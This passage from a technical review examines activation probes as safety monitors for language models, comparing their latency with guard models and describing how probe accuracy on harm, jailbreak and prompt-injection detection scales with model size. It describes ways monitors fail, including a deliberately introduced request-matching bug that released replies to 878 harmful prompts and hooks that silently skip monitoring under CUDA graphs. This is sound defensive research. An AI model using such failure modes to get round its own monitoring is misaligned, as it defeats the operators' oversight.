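| Pooling probe | 3,000 | 29.66 ms | 12% | 6.5 GB |
| Scoring probe | 100,000 | 30.90 ms | 17% | 6.7 GB |
| Attention probe | 35 million | 40.27 ms | 52% | 7.0 GB |
| ToxicChat-T5 | 780 million | 88.33 ms | 234% | 8.0 GB |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 100.32 ms | 280% | 21.1 GB |
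| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 123.21 ms | 366% | 22.8 GB |

Every probe is much faster than every guard model, but the probes still add substantial overhead. The pooling probe has about a millionth as many weights as the model, yet it adds 12% to latency. It has to process every token at each layer, which probably requires dozens of separate kernel launches.

The guard models' latency doesn't match their operation counts either. ToxicChat-T5 more than triples the total time, although it has about a quarter as many parameters as the 3B model, which would suggest an overhead of about 26%. WildGuard has nine times as many parameters as ToxicChat-T5 but adds only a fifth more time. Switching to a much smaller guard model therefore saves a lot of memory here but little time.

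All of these overheads look large because the model generated only one token. If it instead wrote 200 tokens at 20 milliseconds each, checking the prompt with the attention probe would add about 0.35% to the total time, and checking it with Llama Guard 3 would add 2.4%. The probe's delay would still be a seventh of the guard model's, but an operator might accept either. A guard model that also had to check the reply would take longer.

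The pooling probe is the fastest probe but also the least accurate. On ToxicChat, it had an F1 score of 73.5, compared with 82.2 for ToxicChat-T5 and 84.5 for the attention probe. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are harmful with the share of harmful cases caught; 100 is perfect.) On WildGuardMix, a larger collection that includes jailbreak attempts, the pooling probe scored 82.8, the attention probe 88.6 and WildGuard 88.9. An operator who wants a probe on this 3B model to match a guard model's accuracy should therefore expect an overhead closer to 52% than to 12%, at least with this code.

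Meyoyan and Del Corro expect the relative overhead to stay essentially unchanged on stronger models, but they timed only the 3B one. The operation counts support this expectation for the attention probe, which has a block at every layer and would remain at about 1% of the model's weights if developers widened the blocks along with the model. The pooling probe's share of operations would fall. Neither prediction has been tested by measuring latency. Timing the two larger models on which they tested detection wouldn't have helped much, because both are mixture-of-experts models that use only 3 to 4 billion parameters per token.

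### SingProbe under load

The timings closest to production conditions come from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. In *SingProbe Technical Report*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe an openly released probe that they built into SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving language models. They timed it on Ling-3.0-flash, which has 124 billion parameters.

SingProbe joins the activations of three layers, one each from the shallow, middle and deep parts of the model. A small attention block lets each token's score draw on earlier tokens, and a linear classifier then produces ten scores per token. Eight classify the user's request as safe or as one of seven kinds of harm. The other two estimate whether the reply so far is unsafe and whether it contains invented facts. The probe for Ling-3.0-flash has 5.18 million weights. Cui and colleagues tried reading one, two, three,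 five and eight layers. Reading three layers instead of one raised the AUROC for detecting unsafe replies from 0.9648 to 0.9677, and they judged the gains beyond three too small to justify the extra memory and latency.

The timings used prompts of 8,192 tokens and replies of 1,024 tokens, with 1 to 32 requests running at once. Each of eight rounds compared the model's median latency with and without the probe. The table gives the mean overhead and the standard deviation across rounds. "Replies only" means the probe ran during decode but not prefill.

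| Requests at once | Inter-token latency, replies only | Time to first token, replies only | Time to first token, prompts and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18% ± 0.15 | 0.68% ± 0.22 | 0.89% ± 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.33% ± 0.12 | −1.45% ± 4.17 | 2.25% ± 4.86 |
| 4 | 0.30% ± 0.12 | −1.91% ± 5.97 | 1.85% ± 7.77 |
| 8 | 0.26% ± 0.09 | 0.39% ± 1.84 | 1.01% ± 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.42% ± 0.09 | 0.06% ± 3.57 | 0.86% ± 1.15 |
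| 32 | 0.45% ± 0.18 | 1.14% ± 0.93 | 1.34% ± 0.37 |

The probe adds less than 0.5% to inter-token latency at every load, even when it also reads prompts. This is good evidence that a well-integrated probe can run on every token of a large model with little delay. Cui and colleagues don't name the hardware for this test, and they report latency but not lost throughput or memory use.

The effect on time to first token is less certain. When the probe reads prompts, the added time ranges from 0.86% to 2.25%, but at both ends of that range the standard deviation is larger than the mean. The three least variable results are 0.89%, 1.01% and 1.34%, so "about 1%" is a fairer summary. Scoring the prompt may not account for all of this delay. With a single request, the replies-only probe also delayed the first token by 0.68%, although it does nothing during prefill. Cui and colleagues treat the replies-only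 differences as noise, but this one is three times its standard deviation, so the modified serving software may be adding a small delay.

The inter-token overhead they measured seems to grow slightly with the number of simultaneous requests, from 0.18% with one request to 0.45% with 32, although they conclude that overhead doesn't grow. That increase is unimportant by itself, but a busy server may handle many more than 32 requests, and nobody has shown where the increase stops.

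A medical version of the probe took an average of 0.02 milliseconds per token to compute its four scores on the activations of about three million tokens. That is 1/250 of the time taken by one of Xie and colleagues' classifier calls, probably because each launch processed many tokens at once. Cui and colleagues estimate that computing the scores would add 0.06 seconds, or 0.16%, to a 37-second request on a 100-billion-parameter model. Correcting a risky passage takes longer because it requires running a second version of the model alongside the original. This would add about 5% if limited to 64 tokens and adds 63% if the second version runs throughout.

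The main alternative to a probe for moderating replies as the model writes them is a streaming guard model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream, which scores each new token with a separate network of 4 or 8 billion parameters. On three test sets that mark where harmful content begins, SingProbe's average token-level AUROC was 0.948, compared with 0.899 for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. Cui and colleagues built two of those sets, and on the third, built by other researchers, SingProbe and the best Qwen3Guard-Stream both scored 0.955. The safer conclusion is that the probe matches the guard model without needing a second network of that size.

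### Weight counts for 29 models, but no timings

Cui and colleagues also trained SingProbe for 29 open models, from 0.6 billion to 753 billion parameters. Their appendix gives each probe's weight count and detection scores but no latencies, so for overhead it shows only how the probe's share of the weights changes with model size. The table covers the Qwen3.5 models, and its last column is calculated from the weights each model uses per token.

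| Model | Parameters used per token | Probe weights | Probe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 2.23 million | 0.28% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 4.20 million | 0.21% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 5.18 million | 0.13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 8.13 million | 0.09% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 10.1 million | 0.037% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 4.20 million | 0.14% |
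| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 6.17 million | 0.062% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 8.13 million | 0.048% |

The first five models are dense, and among them the probe's share falls with model size, with an exponent of about −0.57. That is close to the −0.55 calculated earlier for a one-layer linear probe on Qwen2.5, as expected for a probe of fixed internal width. The last three are mixture-of-experts models. The largest has almost 15 times as many total parameters as the dense 27B model but uses fewer per token, so the probe's share is higher.

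### What a test across model sizes would need

None of these four studies timed complete requests on models of several sizes.

| Study | Sizes timed with the probe | Timed the model itself | Timed complete requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 1.5B, 7B, 8B | Yes | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Six, from 1.7B to 70B | No | No |
| Meyoyan and Del Corro | 3B | Yes | Yes, with one output token |
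| Cui and colleagues | 124B | Yes | Yes |

In the last two rows, the overhead is 12% or more at 3B and under 0.5% at 124B, but differences in the probes and how they were measured could explain this gap without any effect of model size. The 3B probes read every layer, and their overhead is given as a percentage of the time a one-token request takes. SingProbe reads three layers and runs inside optimised serving software.

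SingProbe's public release includes most of what a proper test of latency across model sizes would need. A researcher could run the five dense Qwen3.5 models with the same probe design and serving software, and send each the same mix of short and long requests at several loads. Adding the mixture-of-experts models would show whether latency depends on total or active parameters. Testing a guard model under the same loads would give operators the comparison they care about.

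The result could depend on the hardware, since developers spread larger models over more chips. The researcher should therefore run the test twice, once with the same number of chips for every model and once with enough chips for every model to run at a similar speed. Sun and colleagues' timings suggest that an all-layer probe would take about 1 millisecond on a model with 120 layers. If both that model and the 1.7B one generated a token every 10 milliseconds, scoring every token would add about 10% to the larger model's generation time and 3.8% to the smaller one's.

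To find the source of any delay, the researcher would also need to time the server in three states: unmodified, copying activations without scoring them, and running the full monitor. The results should give the delay in milliseconds as well as percentages, and should include throughput and memory use. They should also report the slowest requests, since averages can hide occasional long waits.

Finally, the test would need many more rounds to measure time to first token precisely. With two requests at once, SingProbe's result had a standard deviation of 4.86 percentage points between rounds. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point would take about 380 rounds instead of eight. Inter-token latency varied so little that eight rounds gave a standard error below 0.07 points.

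## When does reading activations out of the model cost more than the probe itself?

Reading activations out of the model nearly always adds more overhead than a linear probe itself. The probe needs only a few thousand multiplications to score an activation, but the developer first has to get that activation out of a serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once. Engines such as vLLM and SGLang are fast because they keep the GPU (the chip that runs the model) constantly busy and reuse its memory as soon as a layer's output is no longer needed. The same probe can slow the model by about 1% or make it several times slower, depending on how the developer extracts the activations.

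### Hooks, plug-ins and built-in extraction

The easiest way to read activations is with a hook, a Python function that a developer attaches to a layer and that runs whenever the layer produces an output. PyTorch, the library behind most open models, supports hooks. The function usually copies the activation to host memory (the CPU's memory), where a script can save or score it. This works for small experiments, but it is slow. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that the most resource-intensive part of its experiments was generating text while saving hidden states, not ordinary generation.

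Reading activations is harder in a serving engine, which processes many requests in one batch. The activations of different users sit in one large array, and their positions change as requests start and finish. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the engine's records to identify which rows belong to which request, then compresses the activations and moves them to host memory. When it extracted activations from a single layer of a 30-billion-parameter model, text generation was about 20% slower than with vLLM alone. A linear probe on that layer would add less than a millionth to the model's arithmetic.

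vLLM also has built-in extraction, which Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes. It stores the activations in the same managed memory as the engine's conversation data, then writes them to disk. The first version saved activations only for prompt tokens and made the engine wait for each write, so it suited the collection of training data better than the monitoring of live replies.

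Mistakes in matching activations to requests can defeat a monitor. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built a monitoring system for vLLM and then deliberately introduced such mistakes. They stored scores by batch position instead of by request, and stopped clearing them when a new request took over a position. With the same probes, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed, and the system released replies to 878 previously refused requests from a set of harmful prompts.

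### Why a Python function or a synchronous copy slows everything down

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, and the CPU has to launch each one. Generating a token can take hundreds of launches. *TaxBreak* (2026) explains that the CPU's share of the work grows in proportion to the number of kernels and matters most when each step is short, as in decode.

Engines avoid most of this work by recording the sequence of kernels once as a CUDA graph, then replaying it with far fewer launches. *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026), from LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, reports prefill timings for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on four GPUs. SGLang's two ways of recording graphs made prefill 1.70 and 1.93 times as fast as running without them. The time hardly changed over a 32-fold range of prompt lengths, which suggests that launches, rather than arithmetic, were the limit.

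A Python hook doesn't work when the model runs by replaying a CUDA graph. The graph contains only GPU operations, and NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors* warns that replay skips any CPU code. The hook may therefore never run, in which case the monitor receives no activations and raises no error. The developer can turn graphs off so that the hook runs, but loses their speed advantage.

With a synchronous copy, the CPU waits for the GPU to finish, fetches the activation, and only then launches more work, leaving the GPU idle in the meantime. NVIDIA's *Capture Failures* lists such operations among those that a CUDA graph cannot record.

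Zhang and colleagues measured how much these choices matter on Qwen3-4B with an H100, a data-centre GPU. The last column converts their reported throughput into added time.

| Method | Throughput kept | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Capture and scoring inside the engine's compiled execution | at least 96.4% | up to 3.7% |
| No monitor, but without the engine optimisations that scoring on the CPU rules out | 81–85% | 18–23% |
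| Python hook, graphs off | 35–49% | 104–186% |
| Scoring 15 features on the CPU, 128 requests at once | 22% | 355% |

The last method uses only 15 numbers per token, but it makes generation more than four times slower because the GPU and CPU have to wait for each other every time the monitor reads one of those numbers. Sending less data therefore doesn't help much if the engine still has to stop to send it.

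The fast version avoids stopping by adding an operation to the model that copies the chosen activation into a fixed area of GPU memory. The engine records this copy in the graph with the model's other operations. After each forward pass, a single kernel updates the scores of all active requests. If a score is too high, the GPU itself can end the reply by forcing the end-of-text token.

Zhang and colleagues also guard against the silent failure described above. The added operation writes the current step number next to the activation, and the system refuses any request whose number is out of date. When they removed the capture operation from 384 requests, the system refused all of them.

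Their throughput figures don't include the delay from holding back each reply until it is complete. The system does this so that it can discard the whole text if the monitor flags it, but users have to wait instead of watching the reply appear word by word. The system could release each token once the checks covering it had finished, but then it couldn't withdraw text that the user had already read if the monitor raised an alarm later.

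### Throughput from 4 to 32 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues also ran a monitor with the same structure on larger Qwen3 models. With 32 requests at once and replies of exactly 256 tokens, the monitor reduced throughput by 3.6% on the 4B model and by 0.6% to 1.4% on the 8B, 14B and 32B models. They attribute the smaller overhead to the monitor's work per step staying nearly constant while a forward pass takes longer in a larger model.

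This is the best direct evidence that overhead shrinks with model size, because the engine, workload and monitor design stayed the same. It covers only an eightfold range of sizes, and most of the improvement came between 4B and 8B. Differences among the three larger models are too small to show a trend, since repeated runs without a monitor also varied. The monitors on the larger models had made-up weights, which shouldn't affect timing. On the 4B model, the overhead of a monitor with made-up weights was within 0.1 percentage points of the real one's.

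All the models also ran on a single GPU. The system doesn't support models split across several GPUs, which is how developers serve the largest ones.

### DMI-Lib and the cost of exporting activations

Some developers need the activations themselves, for example to train new probes on live traffic. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a University of Maryland tool that exports activations with little delay.

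Like Zhang and colleagues' system, DMI-Lib adds to the model a copying operation that a CUDA graph can record. The operation puts each activation in a ring buffer, a reserved area of GPU memory that the tool reuses from the start each time it reaches the end. A separate CPU thread moves the data to host memory while the model keeps running, so the model waits only if the buffer fills up. Other threads then match each activation to its request and store it.

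Yu and colleagues compared DMI-Lib with PyTorch hooks and with NNsight, a research library for inspecting models. Their main offline test processed 500 requests on an H100 with Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, reading activations at seven points in every layer. The single-step tests used Qwen3-1.7B. All figures are the time added compared with running the model without extraction.

| Test | DMI-Lib | PyTorch hooks | NNsight |
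|---|---|---|---|
| Complete requests, seven points per layer | 0.4–6.8% | 34.0–59.8% | 54.1–71.2% |
| One prefill step | 1.36% | 114.4% | – |
| One decode step | 5.05% | 116.7% | – |
| Prefill only, all 325 points | 575–726% | 807% | – |

In a test without its ring buffer, DMI-Lib had to call Python at every point where it read activations, and the overhead rose to 22% for prefill and 64% for decode. Almost all of the increase came from slower computation rather than from moving data, because the model could no longer replay its graph. This agrees with the measurements on Zhang and colleagues' system.

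Yu and colleagues tested live serving by sending requests to vLLM at random intervals and exporting the activations of every layer. DMI-Lib added about 6% overhead on average under moderate load. For Llama-3.1-8B, the time per output token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. An older version of vLLM Hook, an IBM plug-in that copied activations synchronously, made the wait for the first token 10 to 15 times as long even with one request per second. The current version captures activations inside CUDA graphs. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) claims this version has "only a small decoding overhead" but gives no figure.

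In the 325-point test, DMI-Lib produced data faster than the link between GPU and CPU could carry it. A larger buffer only postpones the resulting slowdown. When Yu and colleagues let DMI-Lib skip some requests, the overhead fell from 692% to 56%, but a safety monitor that relied on the exported data would miss those requests.

Few safety probes would create that much traffic. The 325 points included attention patterns, which record how strongly each token attends to every other. In a model with 32 attention heads and a hidden dimension of 4,096, a 1,000-token prompt produces 32,000 attention weights per token at each layer, about eight times as many numbers as the token's activation there. With a small set of points, DMI-Lib's overhead in the same kind of test was 13% to 32%, still far above its overhead on complete requests, because prefill produces activations much faster than decode.

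Exporting activations also takes up memory. With a 2 GB buffer, the compiled version of Qwen3-14B could handle 116 requests at once instead of 124, and each step took 3.7% longer. Together, these effects would reduce the machine's maximum output by about 10%, more than the slower steps alone would.

The largest model in these tests has 14 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues give ranges that combine all three models in the main test, so their results don't show whether overhead falls with size.

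### How much data would a probe have to move?

Each number in an activation usually takes two bytes. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and a hidden dimension of 3,584, so one layer produces 7,168 bytes per token and all layers together produce about 201,000. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers and a hidden dimension of 8,192, so it produces 16,384 bytes per token from one layer and about 1.3 million from all of them.

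The table multiplies these by two token rates. The first is 14,000 tokens per second for both models, which Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports for extracting one layer from a trillion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The second is the rate each model could process with the same compute, 400 trillion operations per second, which is about 26,000 tokens per second for the smaller model and 2,800 for the larger.

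| Activations exported | Bytes per token | At 14,000 tokens per second | With equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, one layer | 7,168 | 0.10 GB/s | 0.19 GB/s |
| 72B, one layer | 16,384 | 0.23 GB/s | 0.05 GB/s |
| 7B, all layers | 200,704 | 2.8 GB/s | 5.3 GB/s |
| 72B, all layers | 1,310,720 | 18.4 GB/s | 3.6 GB/s |

PCIe 5.0, the usual link between a modern data-centre GPU and its CPU, has a theoretical bandwidth of about 64 GB/s in each direction. Exporting one layer's activations would use less than half a percent of that in every case. Exporting all 80 layers of the larger model at 14,000 tokens per second would use 29%, if all the data left through one GPU.

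The 72B model produces more activation data per token than the 7B model, but its compute per token is larger by a greater factor, so it produces less data per operation. Reading one layer yields about 0.47 bytes per million operations in the 7B model and 0.11 in the 72B model. Reading all layers yields 13 bytes and 9 bytes, a much smaller decline. These declines follow the same formulas as a linear probe's share of compute, because the probe has one weight for every number it reads.

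If the GPU computes the score, it needs to export only one number per token. At 14,000 tokens per second, four-byte scores take 56 kilobytes per second, compared with 229 megabytes per second for one layer of the 72B model's activations. This reduces the traffic by a factor of 4,096, or by about 330,000 for an all-layer probe. The CPU still has to collect the scores without making the GPU wait, for example by reading each step's scores during the next forward pass.

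Bandwidth is therefore not the main obstacle for a probe on one or a few layers, at any model size. The 20% slowdown with *vLLM-Lens* came from extracting a single layer, which should have used only a tiny part of the link's bandwidth. The likely causes are the tool's Python hooks and its data handling on the CPU.

### Models split across many GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so developers split them across several. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's matrices and computes part of the result. The GPUs then add their parts together, so each has a complete copy of the activation, and a probe can read it from any GPU without extra communication. *vLLM-Lens* captures it on the first GPU only, and Goodfire also waits until the parts have been combined.

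Activations from inside a layer may exist only as slices on different GPUs. DMI-Lib labels each slice with its GPU so that software can join the slices later. A linear probe wouldn't need them joined, because each GPU could compute its part of the weighted sum and share one number per token.

Tensor parallelism raises the monitor's fractional overhead, as does anything else that speeds up the model but not the probe. Running the probe on only one GPU still delays the others, because they have to wait for that GPU before they can combine their next results.

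Yu and colleagues' test on Qwen3-14B hints that overhead rises when a model is split across more GPUs. DMI-Lib's overhead stayed between 1.7% and 3.3%. Four GPUs made the model 2.25 times as fast without DMI-Lib and 2.22 times as fast with it, which implies that the overhead was a little over one percentage point higher on four GPUs than on one. The increase is small, but a frontier model may need many more GPUs. Splitting the model can also slow other tools more. *vLLM-Lens* reports a provisional test in which a new version of NNsight matched the paper's own tool on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four.

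In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs, called a stage, holds a different set of layers and passes its final activation to the next stage. A single-layer probe can run entirely on the stage that holds its layer, but an all-layer probe needs data from every stage, so its score isn't ready until the last stage has finished.

Suppose Qwen2.5-72B is divided into four stages of 20 layers, and a probe on the last stage uses activations from the first 60 layers. The overhead could be negligible or severe, depending on how the developer implements the probe. Each stage normally sends 16,384 bytes per token to the next. Sending the original activations to the probe would take almost a megabyte per token, about 60 times as much. For a linear probe, each stage could instead add its own layers' contribution to a running total and pass that on, which takes four extra bytes per token. An MLP probe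 with 256 hidden units would need 256 running totals, or about a kilobyte per token.

Extraction works on very large models. *vLLM-Lens* supports both kinds of parallelism, and its developers used 16 GPUs to run three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, which also has a trillion parameters, and stored them in about 33 terabytes of compressed files. Neither group timed the same job without extraction, so we can't calculate the overhead from these results.

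### Draft tokens, cached prompts and separate servers

Three common ways of speeding up serving change which activations exist and where. One is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Some draft models take activations from several layers of the large model as input, so the serving engine already has a mechanism for moving them, which Schmitt-Ulms reused for vLLM's built-in extraction. A probe might be able to use the same mechanism with little extra overhead. But the large model also computes activations for proposed tokens that it then rejects. The monitor has to discard the probe's scores for those tokens, or text that never appeared in the output could trigger an alarm. Zhang and colleagues' system doesn't support speculative decoding.

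With prefix caching, the engine saves its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another request starts with the same text, so it doesn't compute new activations for that part. Zhang and colleagues read activations only at the prompt's last token, which the engine always processes. A probe that averages over the whole prompt would also need cached scores or activations for the reused part. Storing a score takes four bytes per token, far less than storing the activation.

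Some operators run prefill on one group of servers and decode on another. A monitor that combines evidence from the prompt and the reply then has to send its partial result from the first group to the second. A linear probe that averages token scores only needs to send a running total and a token count. A probe with an attention block, such as SingProbe, would also have to send the data it keeps about earlier tokens. The transfer is feasible, since SGLang already sends a draft model's hidden states between such servers along with the conversation data (LMSYS, 2026), but no one has measured how it affects a monitor's latency.

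## Do probes on larger models detect harm better and need fewer labels?

Probes on larger models mostly do detect harm better and need fewer labels, although the only controlled study stops at 72 billion parameters. Detection quality affects overhead because if a linear probe misses too much, the developer has to widen it, read more layers or add a second classifier after it, all of which add computation. Every new model also needs its own probe, which takes labelled examples and compute that the per-token figures don't include.

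Wu and Wei, of the University of Washington and Anthropic, designed their study to measure both effects. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples per probe. Base models have not had the later training that turns models into assistants.

Public safety datasets couldn't support this comparison because many are too easy. On 14 of them, a classifier that used only which words appear got an AUROC of at least 0.70. On half of those, an all-layer probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 with just 32 labels, which leaves a larger model little room to improve. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, texts that are identical except for the words that decide the label. In one pair, Bruce Darnell served in either the United States Army (true) or the Marine Corps (false). Another pair is a question about which printer makes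 passable notes, with "twenty pound" notes in one version and "stage money" notes in the other.

The study compared a last-token probe, which reads one layer at the end of the prompt, with an all-layer probe that takes the highest moving average of its token scores. Both probes are linear, so any improvement with model size comes from the model's activations and not from a more complex classifier.

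### Probe error falls as a power of model size

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error (1 minus AUROC) follows a simple formula:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the parameter count in billions, A is the error at one billion parameters, and α sets how quickly the error falls. For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, A is about 0.15 and α about 0.22. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 0.86, and a tenfold increase by about 0.61. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B, and no model was more than 0.012 from the fitted line. This all-layer probe's share of compute also fell by a factor of five over the same range.

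The error fell with size in all five families, but at very different rates. These are the results for the truth task:

| Family | Models | Largest | A | α | Effect of doubling size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 9B | 0.133 | 0.405 | × 0.76 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 31B | 0.145 | 0.335 | × 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 72B | 0.147 | 0.216 | × 0.86 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 32B | 0.152 | 0.174 | × 0.89 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 14B | 0.107 | 0.104 | × 0.93 |

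The slopes for Gemma-4, OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are weakly supported because each family covers a narrow range of model sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the formula to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. It was stable only when the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest, a wider range than any of these three families covers.

Probe error also depends on the model's generation and how long it was trained. Probes on Qwen3.5 have an error of about 0.055 at 9 billion parameters, a level the older Qwen2.5 family reached only at 72 billion. On OLMo-3 7B, the last-token probe's error fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 on the released model. A developer who replaces an old model with a newer one of the same size may therefore get a better probe.

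The other five tasks matter more for a safety monitor, because detecting truth is different from detecting harm. In the sycophancy task, the assistant agrees with a user's claim, and the probe has to detect whether the claim is false. In the policy task, the probe has to detect whether some content breaks a rule shown with it. The general harm task uses plain requests like the one about banknotes. The jailbreak task encodes such requests or puts them inside text that urges the model to comply. The prompt injection task hides them in material that an agent reads, such as emails and web pages. The table covers the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5. The errors come from the fitted lines at a million labels, and the last two columns give the number of labels that brought the measured error down to 0.10.

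| Task | Error, 0.5B | Error, 72B | Labels for 0.10, 7B | Labels for 0.10, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.072 | 0.009 | 920 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 0.154 | 0.020 | 3,000 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | 0.106 | 0.041 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Truth | 0.171 | 0.058 | not reached | 2,900 |
| Policy violation | 0.145 | 0.064 | 220,000 | 88,000 |
| Jailbreak | 0.199 | 0.071 | not reached | 20,000 |

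Probes on the larger model do better on every task, but the improvement is largest where the problem is easiest. A probe on the 72B model separates plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Its error is nearly eight times as high when the same kind of request is inside a jailbreak. The jailbreaks were public templates and simple codes, so nobody was adapting them to beat the probe.

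Detection of policy violations improves slowly, perhaps because the labels for this task are unreliable. They mix human votes, category lists and language model judgements. If some labels are wrong, a better model can't bring the measured error down to zero.

### Larger models need fewer labels

With few labels, every probe is close to chance, an error of 0.5. More labels bring it down towards the floor that the size formula gives. Wu and Wei describe the whole curve for the all-layer probe by adding one constant, B:

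E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labels. The last fraction is the share of the gap between chance and the floor that remains. It equals 1 with no labels and one half when D = B/√N. For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, B is about 3,400. With 10,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.28 for the 0.5B model and 0.075 for the 72B model.

The next table shows the half-way points when each model has its own fit, instead of sharing B.

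| Qwen2.5 model | All-layer probe | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,200 | 1,800 |
| 1.5B | 2,000 | 400 |
| 3B | 980 | 130 |
| 7B | 2,100 | 99 |
| 14B | 850 | 65 |
| 32B | 1,400 | 63 |
| 72B | 240 | 15 |

The all-layer probe's half-way point falls 34-fold from the smallest model to the largest, even though the probe has 30 times as many weights to learn. The fall isn't steady, since the 7B model needs twice as many labels as the 3B, and the 32B needs more than the 14B. A probe at the half-way point is also still far from useful. For the 72B model, the probe gets there with 240 labels but has an error of about 0.28, and reducing the error to 0.10 takes 2,900 labels.

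The square root in the formula is a compromise between model families. When Wu and Wei let the exponent vary on the truth task, it was 0.64 for Qwen3.5, 0.51 for Qwen2.5 and only 0.11 for Ministral-3. With an exponent of one half, a model ten times as large needs about a third as many labels to get half-way, but with 0.11 it needs more than three quarters as many. It is therefore safer to expect that larger models will generally need fewer labels than to use the formula to set a labelling budget.

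### Small models can predict the next one up

A developer could use these formulas to plan a probe before paying to run a large model on thousands of examples. Wu and Wei tested this by fitting the size formula to at least three of a family's smaller models and predicting the probe's error on the next larger one. With the largest number of labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Extending a straight line through the two largest models in the fit gave a prediction within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

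Neighbouring models are often similar, so assuming no improvement is also a reasonable guess. By the stricter standard of predicting within 25% of the measured error, the formula succeeded in 72% of cases and the no-change guess in 49%. The error is harder to predict at smaller numbers of labels. Across the whole range from 32 labels to a million, fewer than half of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error.

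The formulas can also help choose the probe design. For Qwen2.5-32B on the truth task, the formulas predicted from the smaller models that the last-token probe would be better below 9,300 labels and the all-layer probe above. The measured curves crossed at 9,100. In 200 random combinations of model, task and number of labels, the formulas picked the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. A fixed rule of switching at 10,000 labels did so 68% of the time.

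Reading every layer adds little on large models, which matters for overhead. With a million labels on the truth task, the all-layer probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher than the last-token probe's at 0.5B, but less than 0.005 higher at 32B and 72B. Collecting activations from every layer also seemed to be what slowed down the probes that Sun and colleagues timed. If this pattern holds for harmful content, developers of large models could often use the faster last-token probe with almost no loss in detection. That probe couldn't detect harm in the model's replies, though, because it reads only the end of the prompt.

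Wu and Wei also suggest using the formulas to decide whether a larger model or more labels would reach a target error with less compute. They estimate this compute as parameters multiplied by labels, which is proportional to the amount needed to run the examples through the model. In one case, reaching an error of 0.13 would take 14,900 labels on a 7B model or 7,230 on a 14B model, with almost the same compute. In 45 cases where one option needed at least twice as much compute as the other, the formulas picked the lower-compute option 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the best simple rule. But a safety team rarely gets this choice, because it has to monitor whichever model the company deploys.

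### What the formula gives for a trillion parameters

Setting N to 1,000 in the Qwen2.5 formula for truth gives 0.147 × 1,000^(−0.216), an error of about 0.033. That would be clearly better than the 0.056 at 72B, but the extrapolation is unreliable.

The distance alone doesn't rule out extrapolating to a trillion parameters, which is 14 times 72 billion. Wu and Wei have extrapolated further than that. They fitted the formula to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict results for the 32B and 72B models. The 72B model is 24 times as large as the largest model in the fit. The predictions were within 0.02 in 68% of cases, with a median miss of 0.010. But if the predicted error is 0.033, a miss of 0.02 would put the actual error at 0.013 or 0.053.

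The result also depends on the model family. The same calculation gives 0.008 with the constants for Qwen3.5 and 0.052 with those for Ministral-3. A developer whose model belongs to neither family has no basis for choosing between the two sets of constants.

Open models with a trillion parameters are usually mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so it is unclear whether to apply the Qwen2.5 formula to the total or the active count. If 50 billion parameters were active per token, the formula would give 0.033 from the total and 0.063 from the active count. The Qwen and Gemma results described earlier were closer to the values from the total count, but they cover only two small models, which is too little evidence to settle the question.

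Deployed models have had further training to act as assistants, which seems to make them easier to probe. On the assistant versions of Qwen2.5, with 100,000 labels, the last-token probe's error was 0.60 to 0.87 times its error on the base models. Formulas fitted to the base models overestimated the error on the assistant versions at every model size and number of labels, by 0.084 on average, so they need to be refitted on assistant models before a team uses them to plan. So far, Wu and Wei have tested assistant models only on the truth task.

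### What a better AUROC means at a low false positive rate

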